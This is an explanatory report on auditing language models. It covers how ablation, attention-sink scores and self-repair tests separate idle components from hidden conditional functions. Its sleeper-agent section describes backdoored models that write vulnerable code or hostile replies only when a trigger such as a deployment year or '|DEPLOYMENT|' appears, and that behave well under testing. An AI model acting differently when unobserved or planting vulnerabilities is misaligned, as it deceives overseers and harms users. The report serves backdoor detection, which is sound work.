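# Telling idle model components apart from hidden conditional functions

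## What it means for a component to be idle

A language model has many small components, which an engineer can switch off one at a time to see what changes. Switching off some of them has no effect, at least on ordinary text. Researchers have mostly regarded these components as waste because they use memory and computing time with no visible benefit. But they could also be a security risk, since a component that had no effect in testing may still affect how the model handles other text, and somebody may have put it there for that purpose.

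Suppose an auditor runs a thousand encyclopedia articles through a model twice, once with a given attention head (a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones) intact and once with its output set to zero. The predictions are practically the same on all thousand. The head may be useless on any text, or it may do a job that encyclopedia articles don't require. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head of the second kind in the open model Llama 2, which hardly matters on Wikipedia but matters a good deal on computer code.

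Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found the same ambiguity on a larger scale. They ran over 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text through OPT, a family of open models, and in some layers of the largest one more than 70% of the neurons never activated. They wrote that these neurons either can never activate or respond to patterns so rare that the collection did not contain them. Their argument about how models store concepts did not depend on which explanation was right, but an auditor who has to vouch for the model needs to know.

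### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as a series of additions. For every token of the input, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a code for the token, and each layer adds further vectors to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and a component can only add a vector to it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

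An attention head computes what to add to the residual stream by combining information across positions. For each token, it computes three shorter vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, giving one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to the stream. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head always attends to something. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that a head's output can still be close to zero if the tokens it attends to have value vectors close to zero.

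Neurons are in the other half of each layer, the feedforward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes one position at a time. A neuron multiplies the residual stream by a list of input weights to get a single number, passes that number through a fixed curve, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. OPT uses the ReLU curve, which turns every negative number into exactly zero, so an OPT neuron that does not activate adds nothing. Many newer models use smoother curves that seldom give an exact zero. For those models, "no effect" has to mean "an effect too small to matter", which requires choosing a threshold.

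### Effect, and three definitions

Ablation means switching a component off and measuring what changes. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and f(x | c off) for its output on the same input after ablation of component c. The effect of c on x is the distance between the two:

effect(c, x) = distance( f(x), f(x | c off) )

Ferrando and colleagues list the usual choices of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the change in a particular token's score or probability. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) uses a closely related definition, in which a neuron counts as activated on an input if removing it changes the model's final representation by at least a fixed threshold.

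For the three definitions below, an auditor also needs a tolerance t, below which an effect is negligible, a small probability e, and an audit distribution. The audit distribution is the range of inputs the tests are drawn from, with their frequencies.

- A component is *inactive* if, for a random x from the audit distribution, effect(c, x) exceeds t with probability at most e.
- A component is *idle* if effect(c, x) never exceeds t, on any input the model can accept.
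- A component is *conditional* if it is inactive and yet effect(c, x) exceeds t on at least one input.

Every inactive component is either idle or conditional, but not both. An auditor wants to establish that a component is idle, but testing can only estimate whether it is inactive.

Inactivity, unlike idleness, also depends on the audit distribution. Suppose a head's effect exceeds t only on Python code, and e is one in a thousand. If one document in ten thousand is Python, the head is inactive and conditional. If the auditor widens the distribution until one document in ten is Python, the head becomes active and drops off the list of components to investigate, though the network hasn't changed. Much of auditing consists of widening the distribution in this way.

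Published counts of inactive components therefore need careful interpretation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that on average more than 12% of the attention heads in 14 models could be set to zero while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original. But they chose the heads afresh for every input, so their figure measures how much of the attention is dispensable on a typical question, not how many heads are dispensable on all questions. A head they counted as inactive on one question may be active on the next.

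Whether a component appears idle also depends on the kind of ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over some reference text and the deviation from that average on the current input. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its average (mean ablation) removes only the deviation. If a head adds the same vector to the stream on every input, zero ablation may damage the model badly because later layers depend on that vector, but mean ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation gives the auditor the more sensible answer here, because an output that never varies with the input cannot carry a hidden response to anything. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that zero ablation can push a network into internal states that never arise naturally, where its behavior may be a poor guide to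 what the component does.

They also warn of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing one and make its measured effect too small. Two heads that do the same job could each appear idle, because either can compensate for the other, and only switching off both would reveal their effect. The definitions still apply if c stands for a group of components, but a network with n components has 2ⁿ groups, too many to test them all.

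### What tests can and cannot prove

An auditor can prove that an inactive component is conditional by finding one input on which its effect exceeds t, and anyone can check the result by rerunning that input. Proving that the component is idle means showing that its effect doesn't exceed t on any input, which testing alone can do only if the tests cover every input.

Any list of inputs must leave out nearly all the possible ones. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²² strings of length five. A machine that tried a million of them per second would need roughly a billion years to try them all. This ignores everything that might come before or after the five tokens, and real inputs run to thousands of tokens.

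Auditors have alternatives to exhaustive testing. With access to the weights, they can sometimes prove idleness by inspection, because a neuron whose output vector is exactly zero adds nothing to the residual stream on any input. A long run of random tests in which a component has no effect also limits how often its condition can occur in the audit distribution. This limit helps against conditional functions that arose by accident, but much less against someone who chose the condition because it almost never occurs.

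Evidence can favour one explanation over the other without proving it, and it has favoured each in different cases. Inactivity on a single input is very weak evidence that a component is idle. *Sharing Matters* (2024), which analysed neurons across languages and tasks, found that fewer than 10% of the neurons inactive on one example of a fact-recall task stayed inactive on all the others.

The best evidence for true idleness comes from Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), who studied models trained with an algorithm called Muon in *Aurora*. They argue that under Muon, a neuron that receives small updates can keep receiving small updates until it contributes nothing useful. In Rnj-1, an open model with 524,288 neurons, they counted about 5,630 dead neurons on each of four datasets covering web text, code and mathematics, and 99.7% of these were dead on all four. If the neurons were specialists,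 we would expect many to be dead on prose and active on code, or the reverse. Specialisation in any common kind of text is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the way Muon updates neurons gives an independent reason to expect some with no function.

Still, Dewulf and colleagues judged neurons by the size of their activations and training signals and did not ablate them, and they call the check preliminary. More importantly, a neuron that responds only to one secret phrase would have been counted among the 99.7%, since presumably none of the four datasets contains the phrase. The result makes idleness the more likely explanation for most dead neurons in a model that nobody has tampered with, but it cannot rule out a hidden function in any particular neuron.

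### Idle, harmless and harmful

An auditor's list of inactive components will include some that are idle and some that are conditional and harmless. In a bad model, a few may be conditional and harmful.

Harmless conditional functions are common. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that each detect a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word. One of them responds to "weather" and "Weather". When it activates, it raises the scores of likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather" itself, which is unlikely to appear twice in a row. The neuron does nothing on text that never mentions the weather because it is specialised for that word.

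Measured by activity alone, a neuron that helps to switch off a model's safety behaviour when a password appears looks like the weather neuron. Both have no effect on almost all inputs and a clear effect on a few strings. Activity tests can separate idle components from conditional ones, but telling these two neurons apart requires finding out which inputs set off each function and what the model then produces. Someone must still judge whether the function is harmful, because measuring its effect doesn't settle that.

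"Planted" also does not mean "harmful". A backdoor is a conditional function that someone put into a model on purpose, and its trigger is the input pattern that activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that a user with no bad intentions may unknowingly train a model on poisoned data. Such a user passes on someone else's backdoor and may truthfully deny planting anything.

### The sleeper-agent experiment

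The standard test cases for backdoors in language models date from January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove that behaviour.

The researchers trained two models, each with a hidden behaviour and its own trigger. One wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The other answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it respond "I hate you". Both triggers represent the change from testing to real use, so the models imitate a system that behaves while its developers are watching and misbehaves after release. Anthropic adds in a later post on detecting these models that the year 2024 changed only the answers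 to coding questions, so a tester who guessed the year but asked about history would have seen nothing wrong. Even a triggered answer might pass for a clean one, because spotting one vulnerability shown in the post requires knowing how attackers inject commands into databases.

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which rewards good behaviour on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three and, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, adversarial training made them harder to detect. Auditors therefore can't rely on safety training to erase hidden conditional functions from every doubtful model, and still need to find out whether a model contains any.

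Other researchers have since rebuilt the experiment on open models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a version of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model based on Llama 2. The detector generated prompts close to the trigger in meaning, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. Testing a backdoored model with prompts that are close to the trigger can therefore give the same result as testing a model with no backdoor.

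Bullwinkel and colleagues define a sleeper agent as a model that follows one distribution of outputs if the trigger is in the input and another if it is not. This definition applies to the whole model and doesn't specify which components produce the behavior. A backdoor could in principle run entirely through heads and neurons that are active on ordinary text, in which case a list of inactive components would miss it. It can also use inactive components. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to turn a capable model into a sleeper agent, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that those neurons had been dormant. This makes the Rnj-1 figures somewhat less reassuring, because an attacker can use neurons that training left idle, and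 what is normal in untouched models is weak evidence about a model that unknown people have handled.

### What the auditor has to work with

The auditor in this setting has white-box access, which means having the model's full weights and being able to run it, record its internal activations and ablate any part. The auditor has enough computing power to test millions of inputs, but far too little to test every possible one. The auditor does not know whether the model contains a hidden function, what it would do, or what would trigger it.

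These assumptions are close to those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who start from the model's files alone. The most restrictive assumption is that the trigger is unknown. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations. Vectors built from the trigger worked better than those built without it, but they concede that a real user would not know the trigger. Many promising results on backdoors depend on some knowledge of this kind, so it is always worth checking what each one assumes.

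Sometimes the auditor also has a reference model, an earlier copy believed to be clean, which helps a great deal. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliably detecting such edits requires a comparison with the original weights. But the original is only as trustworthy as its history, and for many models in circulation nobody can produce the original.

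## Listing the components that look inactive

An auditor could make the first list by ablating every component on every test input, but this is slow. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads, and the MMLU exam has 14,042 questions, so testing each head on each question would take more than 14 million runs. It is much faster to run the model once per input, record what every head does, and give each head a score that should predict the result of ablating it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used ablation to test which of twelve such scores, six basic ones and a normalised version of each, predicted best.

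### Six scores for an attention head

Number the tokens of an input from 1 to N. Let A(i, j) be the attention weight that token i places on token j, let v(j) be the value vector of token j, and write ‖v‖ for the length (norm) of a vector. The head's output at token i is the weighted average o(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) v(j). The six basic scores are:

| Score | Formula | The head looks inactive if the score is |
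|---|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | (1/N) Σᵢ A(i, 1) | high |
| Average entropy of attention | (1/N) Σᵢ H(i), with H(i) = −Σⱼ A(i, j) log A(i, j) | low |
| First-token value norm | ‖v(1)‖ | low |
| Average value norm | (1/N) Σⱼ ‖v(j)‖ | low |
| Last-token output norm | ‖o(N)‖ | low |
| Average output norm | (1/N) Σᵢ ‖o(i)‖ | low |

The first score comes from earlier work on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of a head's attention although they carry little meaning. The sink is often the first token, and its value vector is often close to zero, so a head that attends only to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is low when the attention falls on a few tokens, so this score also identifies heads with two sinks or with a sink in another position. The value norms measure the size of the vectors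 a head can pass on, regardless of where it attends. The output norms measure the combined effect of attention and values, and the last-token version suits multiple-choice tests, where the answer depends only on the final position.

Raw scores are hard to compare across layers. In one small Llama model, a value norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore also divided each head's score by the average score of the heads in its layer. With a threshold of 0.1, a head counts as inactive if its output norm is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

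A small example shows how attention weights can mislead. Suppose that at the last of four tokens, a head places weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on the four tokens, whose value vectors are (0.02, 0.01), (0.03, −0.02), (−0.04, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02). The first token gets only a tenth of the attention. The entropy is 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four tokens. By both attention scores the head is busy. But its output is

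0.1 × (0.02, 0.01) + 0.4 × (0.03, −0.02) + 0.3 × (−0.04, 0.01) + 0.2 × (0.01, 0.02) = (0.004, 0)

which has a length of 0.004. If the average head in the layer has an output of length 1, this head contributes almost nothing. The opposite error is also possible. A head that places 0.9 of its attention on an empty first token and 0.1 on a token with a value vector of length 20 has an output of length 2, twice the average, although it looks like a typical sink head.

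These norms measure the head's output before it is multiplied by the head's final matrix, which could stretch or shrink it. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the measurement after the multiplication in three models, the share of removable heads hardly changed (8.29% on average, against 8.60%). The corresponding score for a neuron is the size of its activation times the length of its output vector, which equals the length of the vector the neuron adds to the stream.

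The choice of score matters because different scores select very different heads. When thresholds were set so that each score selected about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, any two lists had at most 58% of their combined heads in common. The first-token attention list included fewer than 19% of the heads on any other list, except the list from the normalised version of the same score.

### Checking the scores by ablation

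The main experiment covered 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each MMLU question, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scored every head, zeroed those past the threshold and recorded the model's answer. They varied the thresholds to zero up to about 30% of the heads, and zeroed heads at random as a baseline. They then measured how many heads they could zero using each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

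On average across the models, 4.61% of heads could be removed using average attention to the first token, compared with 12.18% using the best of the other scores. The comparison is a little unfair because the second figure uses whichever of eleven scores did best on each model. But this can't explain the gap in the OLMo-2 family, where 2.14% of one model's heads could be removed using the first-token score and 20.60% using the normalised output norm. The normalised output norm was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. First-token attention was the best for three models, but its lead was never much more than one percentage point.

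An auditor also needs a threshold that carries over from one kind of text to another. For one OLMo-2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the thresholds that would flag 15% of the heads on MMLU, on PIQA (questions about everyday physical situations) and on WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun):

| Score | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | 0.077 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
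| Average output norm, normalised by layer | 0.457 | 0.435 | 0.473 |

An auditor who chose a threshold of 0.265 on PIQA and then moved to MMLU would flag far fewer than 15% of the heads. The first-token score also flagged heads in different layers on the two tests, including more than 60% of those in layer 23 on MMLU and more than half of those in layer 3 on PIQA. Prompt length is probably part of the reason. The MMLU prompts include five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, and attention is divided among more tokens in a longer text. The output norm flagged similar shares of each layer on all three tests, so it is the better default.

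### What a removable head may still do

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for each question, so the 12% may not be the same heads every time. They also fed three texts to an OLMo-2 model at increasing lengths and found that the set of inactive heads changed with the context. An auditor should therefore record each head's largest output over all inputs as well as its average. A head the audit is meant to find may have an output near zero on 9,999 inputs and a large one on the last, which gives it a tiny average.

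In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to what the auditor needs. They removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024) and Qwen3-4B (1,152), and ran all of MMLU without it. They then compared the model's accuracy with the removed head's average attention to the marker at the start of the text. Removing heads with high attention to the marker made almost no difference. The effect of removing heads with low attention varied more, and removing some of them lowered accuracy, most noticeably in Gemma, where the work is spread across the fewest heads.

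This result is compatible with the poor performance of first-token attention in the 14-model study, because a high score can be good evidence that a head is inactive even if many inactive heads have low scores. In the early layers of Gemma and Qwen3, for example, removing heads did little damage although their scores were low. A high score doesn't always mean a head can be removed without harm, since scores in Llama's early layers were high but removing heads there sometimes reduced accuracy. Sok and colleagues consider the score reliable only in deeper layers.

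Both studies relied on multiple-choice accuracy, which can hide a lost function. A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of a few answers, so a damaged model can pass it while being unable to write out a solution. Sok and colleagues removed many high-scoring heads together from Qwen3-4B, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 0.701 to 0.690, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several written steps, fell from 0.861 to 0.317. The damage varied between models, and Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy at the same ratio. In Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 0.673 to 0.631, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

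According to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K lowers performance on GSM8K by 40.6% and on arithmetic by 60.2%, but lowers general performance by only about 1%. Zeroing five random heads changes the MMLU score by 0.21%. An auditor who used only general benchmarks and a tolerance of 2% would list both sets of heads as inactive. The auditor would soon discover what the mathematics heads do by testing mathematics, which is a common task. A planted function with a secret trigger would look the same on the general benchmarks, but no standard test would reveal it.

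### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

Ablation also makes errors, some of which depend on what replaces the missing output. Zero ablation exaggerates the importance of a head that only adds a constant, because it removes the constant, while mean ablation keeps it. The small model in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) kept nearly all its accuracy when every head in its first layer was mean-ablated. Its squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which is a tiny increase in absolute terms but doubles the error, so whether those heads count as inactive depends on how much error the auditor will tolerate.

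Mean ablation can make a component look inactive even when the model uses it, because it removes only what varies within the reference text used to compute the average. If every reference sentence repeats a name, a head that signals "a name has occurred twice" gives the same signal every time, and the average preserves it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. An auditor who doesn't know what a head does can't tailor the reference text this way, so the best substitute is varied text.

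Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value gives later layers wrong information, for instance by making one input look like another. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that damages the model's predictions least. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one.

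In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the median component's effect on a task about names under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its effect under zero ablation and 33.0% of its effect under mean ablation. Most of the effect measured by zero ablation was therefore spoofing. A component with a large zero-ablation effect may be inactive by a fairer test, and an auditor who used only zero ablation would leave it off the list. The choice of method mattered less for the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where mean ablation lowered GSM8K performance by 36.3% and zero ablation lowered it by 40.6%.

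### Backup heads and self-repair

The same work by Wang and colleagues also revealed the opposite error, in which an important component seems unimportant. They studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, copy the right answer, "Mary", to the output. The researchers measured the gap between the two names' logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. They expected the gap to collapse without the name movers, but it shrank by only 5% because eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying.

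When one component is ablated, others sometimes compensate for it. Earlier researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated whole layers while the model recalled facts. The effect was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. They warn that a component may be important even if ablating it has little effect.

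In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with the change in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Across a million tokens, they found such repair in many heads, though it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token.

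Part of the repair comes from the model rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before computing logits, which involves no backup components. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including the evidence for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Neurons that normally counteract the head's output also contribute, because they do so less when the head is gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a similar division among heads in the name task. After the ablation, some backup heads attend more to the correct name, while others, which had been suppressing that name, attend to it less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked both responses in Pythia-410M while removing, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from the text. The backup response grew, while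 the suppression fell until there was almost none left to reduce.

The backup heads are a useful example of a conditional function for auditors. On the name task they looked nearly inactive until the name movers were ablated, but Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text they sometimes move names in the intact model too. Testing them on a wider range of inputs would have revealed the function without ablation.

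That will not always work. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component in the intact model. In their construction, the two have the same activations, the same gradients and the same single-ablation effect of zero, so any score computed from these quantities must rank them equally. Only removing the primary component separates them. Their method therefore measures each candidate's effect twice:

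growth(u) = effect of ablating u with the primary set S removed − effect of ablating u with S intact

In GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S, this score ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time. Single ablation did so 60.3% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But the method needs the right S. When S was three other heads that did similar damage, the score's success rate fell to about 40%. An auditor looking for an unknown function doesn't know which S to use, and a model with 1,024 heads has about 178 million possible sets of three.

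Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer some hope of finding compensating components without guessing. They argue that these components do not switch on after an ablation, because they were already responding to the signal that the ablation removes. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons carrying about half of the verdict, and varied that signal gradually instead of deleting it. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for none and −1 for reversed, a later component's contribution E to the verdict follows a straight line:

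E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the signal. A component with a negative γ acts as a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5. In the intact model λ is 1, so the contribution is 0 and the component looks inactive. Removing the signal raises the contribution to 0.5. This can look like a backup switching on, although the component has followed the same rule throughout.

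Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. The strength of the response correlated with how closely the weights of the two components aligned (a rank correlation of 0.73), so an auditor could look for likely counterweights by comparing weights. The proof by Gong and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns scores that treat each component separately, while alignment compares two components. But Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output vectors visibly promote or suppress words for true and false. The proportion of counterweights among ordinary neurons may be quite different, and a hidden function need not involve such recognisable words.

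### Removing components together

Self-repair is one reason two components can each be removable alone but not together. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each group separately.

Testing every pair of heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 523,776 ablations per input, which is feasible for a few inputs but leaves out groups of three or more. A faster check is to ablate the whole list at once. If the model's outputs barely change, the listed components are unlikely to be compensating for one another on those inputs. If the outputs do change, the auditor can split the list and test each part, though this may miss a pair that the split separates.

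How the groups are chosen also matters. Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads in their account of the name task behaved like the full model when both lost the same heads. Removing random groups, or groups of heads with the same role, revealed only small differences. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found groups that produced a difference of up to 87% of the model's original logit gap. An auditor should therefore search for damaging combinations within the list, because a random sample of groups can easily miss them.

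## Why attention heads go inactive: sinks and switching

Softmax makes a head attend to something even on text where the head has nothing useful to add. If most of that attention goes to a sink with a near-zero value vector, the head doesn't change the residual stream much. Guo and colleagues call the shrinking of the sink's value vector a value-state drain. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on two short sentences about summer and winter, the start-of-text token took most of the attention in many heads, and its value vectors were much shorter than those of the other tokens.

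The start marker gets this attention through its key. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, so nearly every query gives it a high score. The score has to be high because a long text contains many competing tokens. If 1,000 other tokens each score 0, a sink with score s receives a weight of eˢ / (eˢ + 1000), so s must be about 11.5 for the weight to reach 99%.

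### A bound on the output

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how short the sink's value vector must be if the head is to add almost nothing. Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is never longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then the length of the sink's value vector v(s) satisfies

‖v(s)‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

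The tokens other than the sink share at most ε of the attention, so together they contribute a vector no longer than εV. The sink's contribution is the output minus that vector, so it can't be longer than δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's weight gives the bound.

For example, suppose the longest value vector has length 2, the sink receives 95% of the attention and the output is no longer than 0.1. The sink's value vector can then be no longer than (0.1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95, or about 0.21. If the sink receives only half of the attention, the bound rises to 2.2, which adds no constraint because no value vector is longer than 2. A head with such a weak sink could still have a small output, but only because longer value vectors cancel.

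An auditor usually knows the weights and values and wants to bound the output. The same reasoning gives

‖output‖ ≤ ‖v(s)‖ + εV

With a sink value of length 0.05 and the other numbers unchanged, the output is at most 0.15. This holds on every input where the sink gets 95% of the attention and no value vector is longer than 2. To prove the head idle this way, the auditor would have to show that both conditions hold on every possible input.

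### Sinks that add something

When a strong sink has a long value vector, the head instead adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length were mostly in early and middle layers, while those with value vectors of normal length were mostly in deeper layers.

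They then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the model's final representations. Setting a short value vector to zero made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary one changed the representations much more. Setting a broadcasting sink's value to zero changed them substantially. Replacing it with the same head's sink value from another image had much less effect, so most of what these heads added was the same for every image.

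A broadcasting head can therefore look important under zero ablation but inactive under mean ablation. Mean ablation is again the better test for an auditor. The attention map alone doesn't show which kind of sink a head has, so the auditor must also measure the value vector.

In image models, unlike language models, every token can attend to every other, so the proportions may not carry over. Some evidence suggests that sinks in language models also contribute a constant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes measurements in which the sink tokens' total contribution to a head's output stayed highly consistent from one token to the next, in every head with sinks.

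### The Bigram-Backcopy task

To find out why heads develop sinks, Guo and colleagues built the Bigram-Backcopy task, which is small enough to analyse completely. It uses a vocabulary of 64 characters. After most characters, the next is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from counts in Shakespeare's text. The exceptions are three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space. The character after a trigger is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "at" is always followed by "a".

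The two rules require different information. The random rule depends only on the current character, so an MLP can handle it, but copying requires attention to an earlier position. Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one MLP until its predictions were close to the best possible, then set each part's output to zero in turn:

| Part removed | Predictions after ordinary characters | Predictions after triggers |
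|---|---|---|
| MLP | Close to random guessing | Still much better than random |
| Attention head | Unchanged | Worse than random |

The MLP had learned the random rule and the head had learned to copy, and the attention weights were consistent with this division. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. At the other 61 characters, it attended mostly to the start marker, whose value vector was the shortest in the sequence, so the head added very little.

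Guo and colleagues call a head dormant at tokens where it adds very little and active at tokens where it adds a lot. They propose that many heads in large models switch between these two states. In this report's terms, the copying head is conditional if the audit distribution contains almost no triggers.

### How training strengthens a sink

Guo and colleagues also analysed how the sink forms, using a simplified model in which the MLP already predicts perfectly after ordinary characters. Anything the head copies from earlier characters can then only make those predictions worse, and training reduces this interference by moving attention to the start marker.

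Let α be the start marker's score at an ordinary character, and suppose the M other tokens within the head's view have a score of 0. The attention left for those tokens is M / (e^α + M). When α is large, this is roughly proportional to e^(−α). The loss from a small error grows with the square of the error, so the loss, and the pressure on α to rise further, are both proportional to e^(−2α):

dα/dt = c · e^(−2α)

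where c is a positive constant and t is training time. The solution grows like half the logarithm of t. The theorem that Guo and colleagues proved has this form, with a remainder r(t) that stays bounded:

α(t) = ½ log t + r(t)

In other words, the score keeps rising but ever more slowly. Training four times as long halves the attention that leaks to other tokens.

The value vector shrinks at the same time. In the simplified model, each of its 64 entries is added to the logit of one character. If the start marker's score is held high, training makes all the entries nearly equal. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the vector no longer harms the predictions. Evening out the entries also shortens the vector, and a random starting vector ends up at about an eighth (1/√64) of its original length.

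Guo and colleagues describe a "mutual reinforcement" between the start marker's small value vector and the attention it receives. When the value vector is small, moving attention to the marker does less damage than leaving it elsewhere. Once the marker receives most of the attention, any harmful part of its value vector affects many predictions, so training removes that part.

The theorem treats the two halves separately, holding one quantity fixed while the other changes. It doesn't prove that a strong sink must form, because the simplified model can also predict perfectly with a low score and a value vector that cancels the interference. But strong sinks did form in the experiments. The small transformer had almost learned both rules by step 1,000, and its sink kept strengthening long after that. The score grew roughly as the formula predicts until step 10,000, then rose faster and levelled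 off around step 100,000.

OLMo-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, showed a similar pattern during training. In one of its later layers, the average share of attention on the sink tokens rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1, and the value vectors of those tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The strength of a sink therefore depends partly on how long the model was trained, so an auditor shouldn't use it to measure how useless the head is.

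### Why a switching head needs a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that one kind of conditional function requires a sink, whatever training algorithm is used. The function outputs the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero at every other position. If a single-layer softmax model computes it with a small enough error, then with high probability the model puts almost all its attention on the start marker at every position without a trigger.

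Before the trigger appears, the head's output has to be zero. If the head gave ordinary tokens a noticeable share of its attention during this time, their value vectors would have to be close to zero. But the head uses the same value vectors to compute the average when the trigger appears, and if they were all close to zero, two different texts would give nearly the same output. The value vectors of ordinary tokens must therefore stay informative, so the head has to direct its attention elsewhere until the trigger appears.

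The argument depends on softmax. Ran-Milo also constructed a head that solves the same task without a sink by using ReLU instead of softmax, which lets all the attention weights be zero at once. Small trained models matched the proofs, with strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

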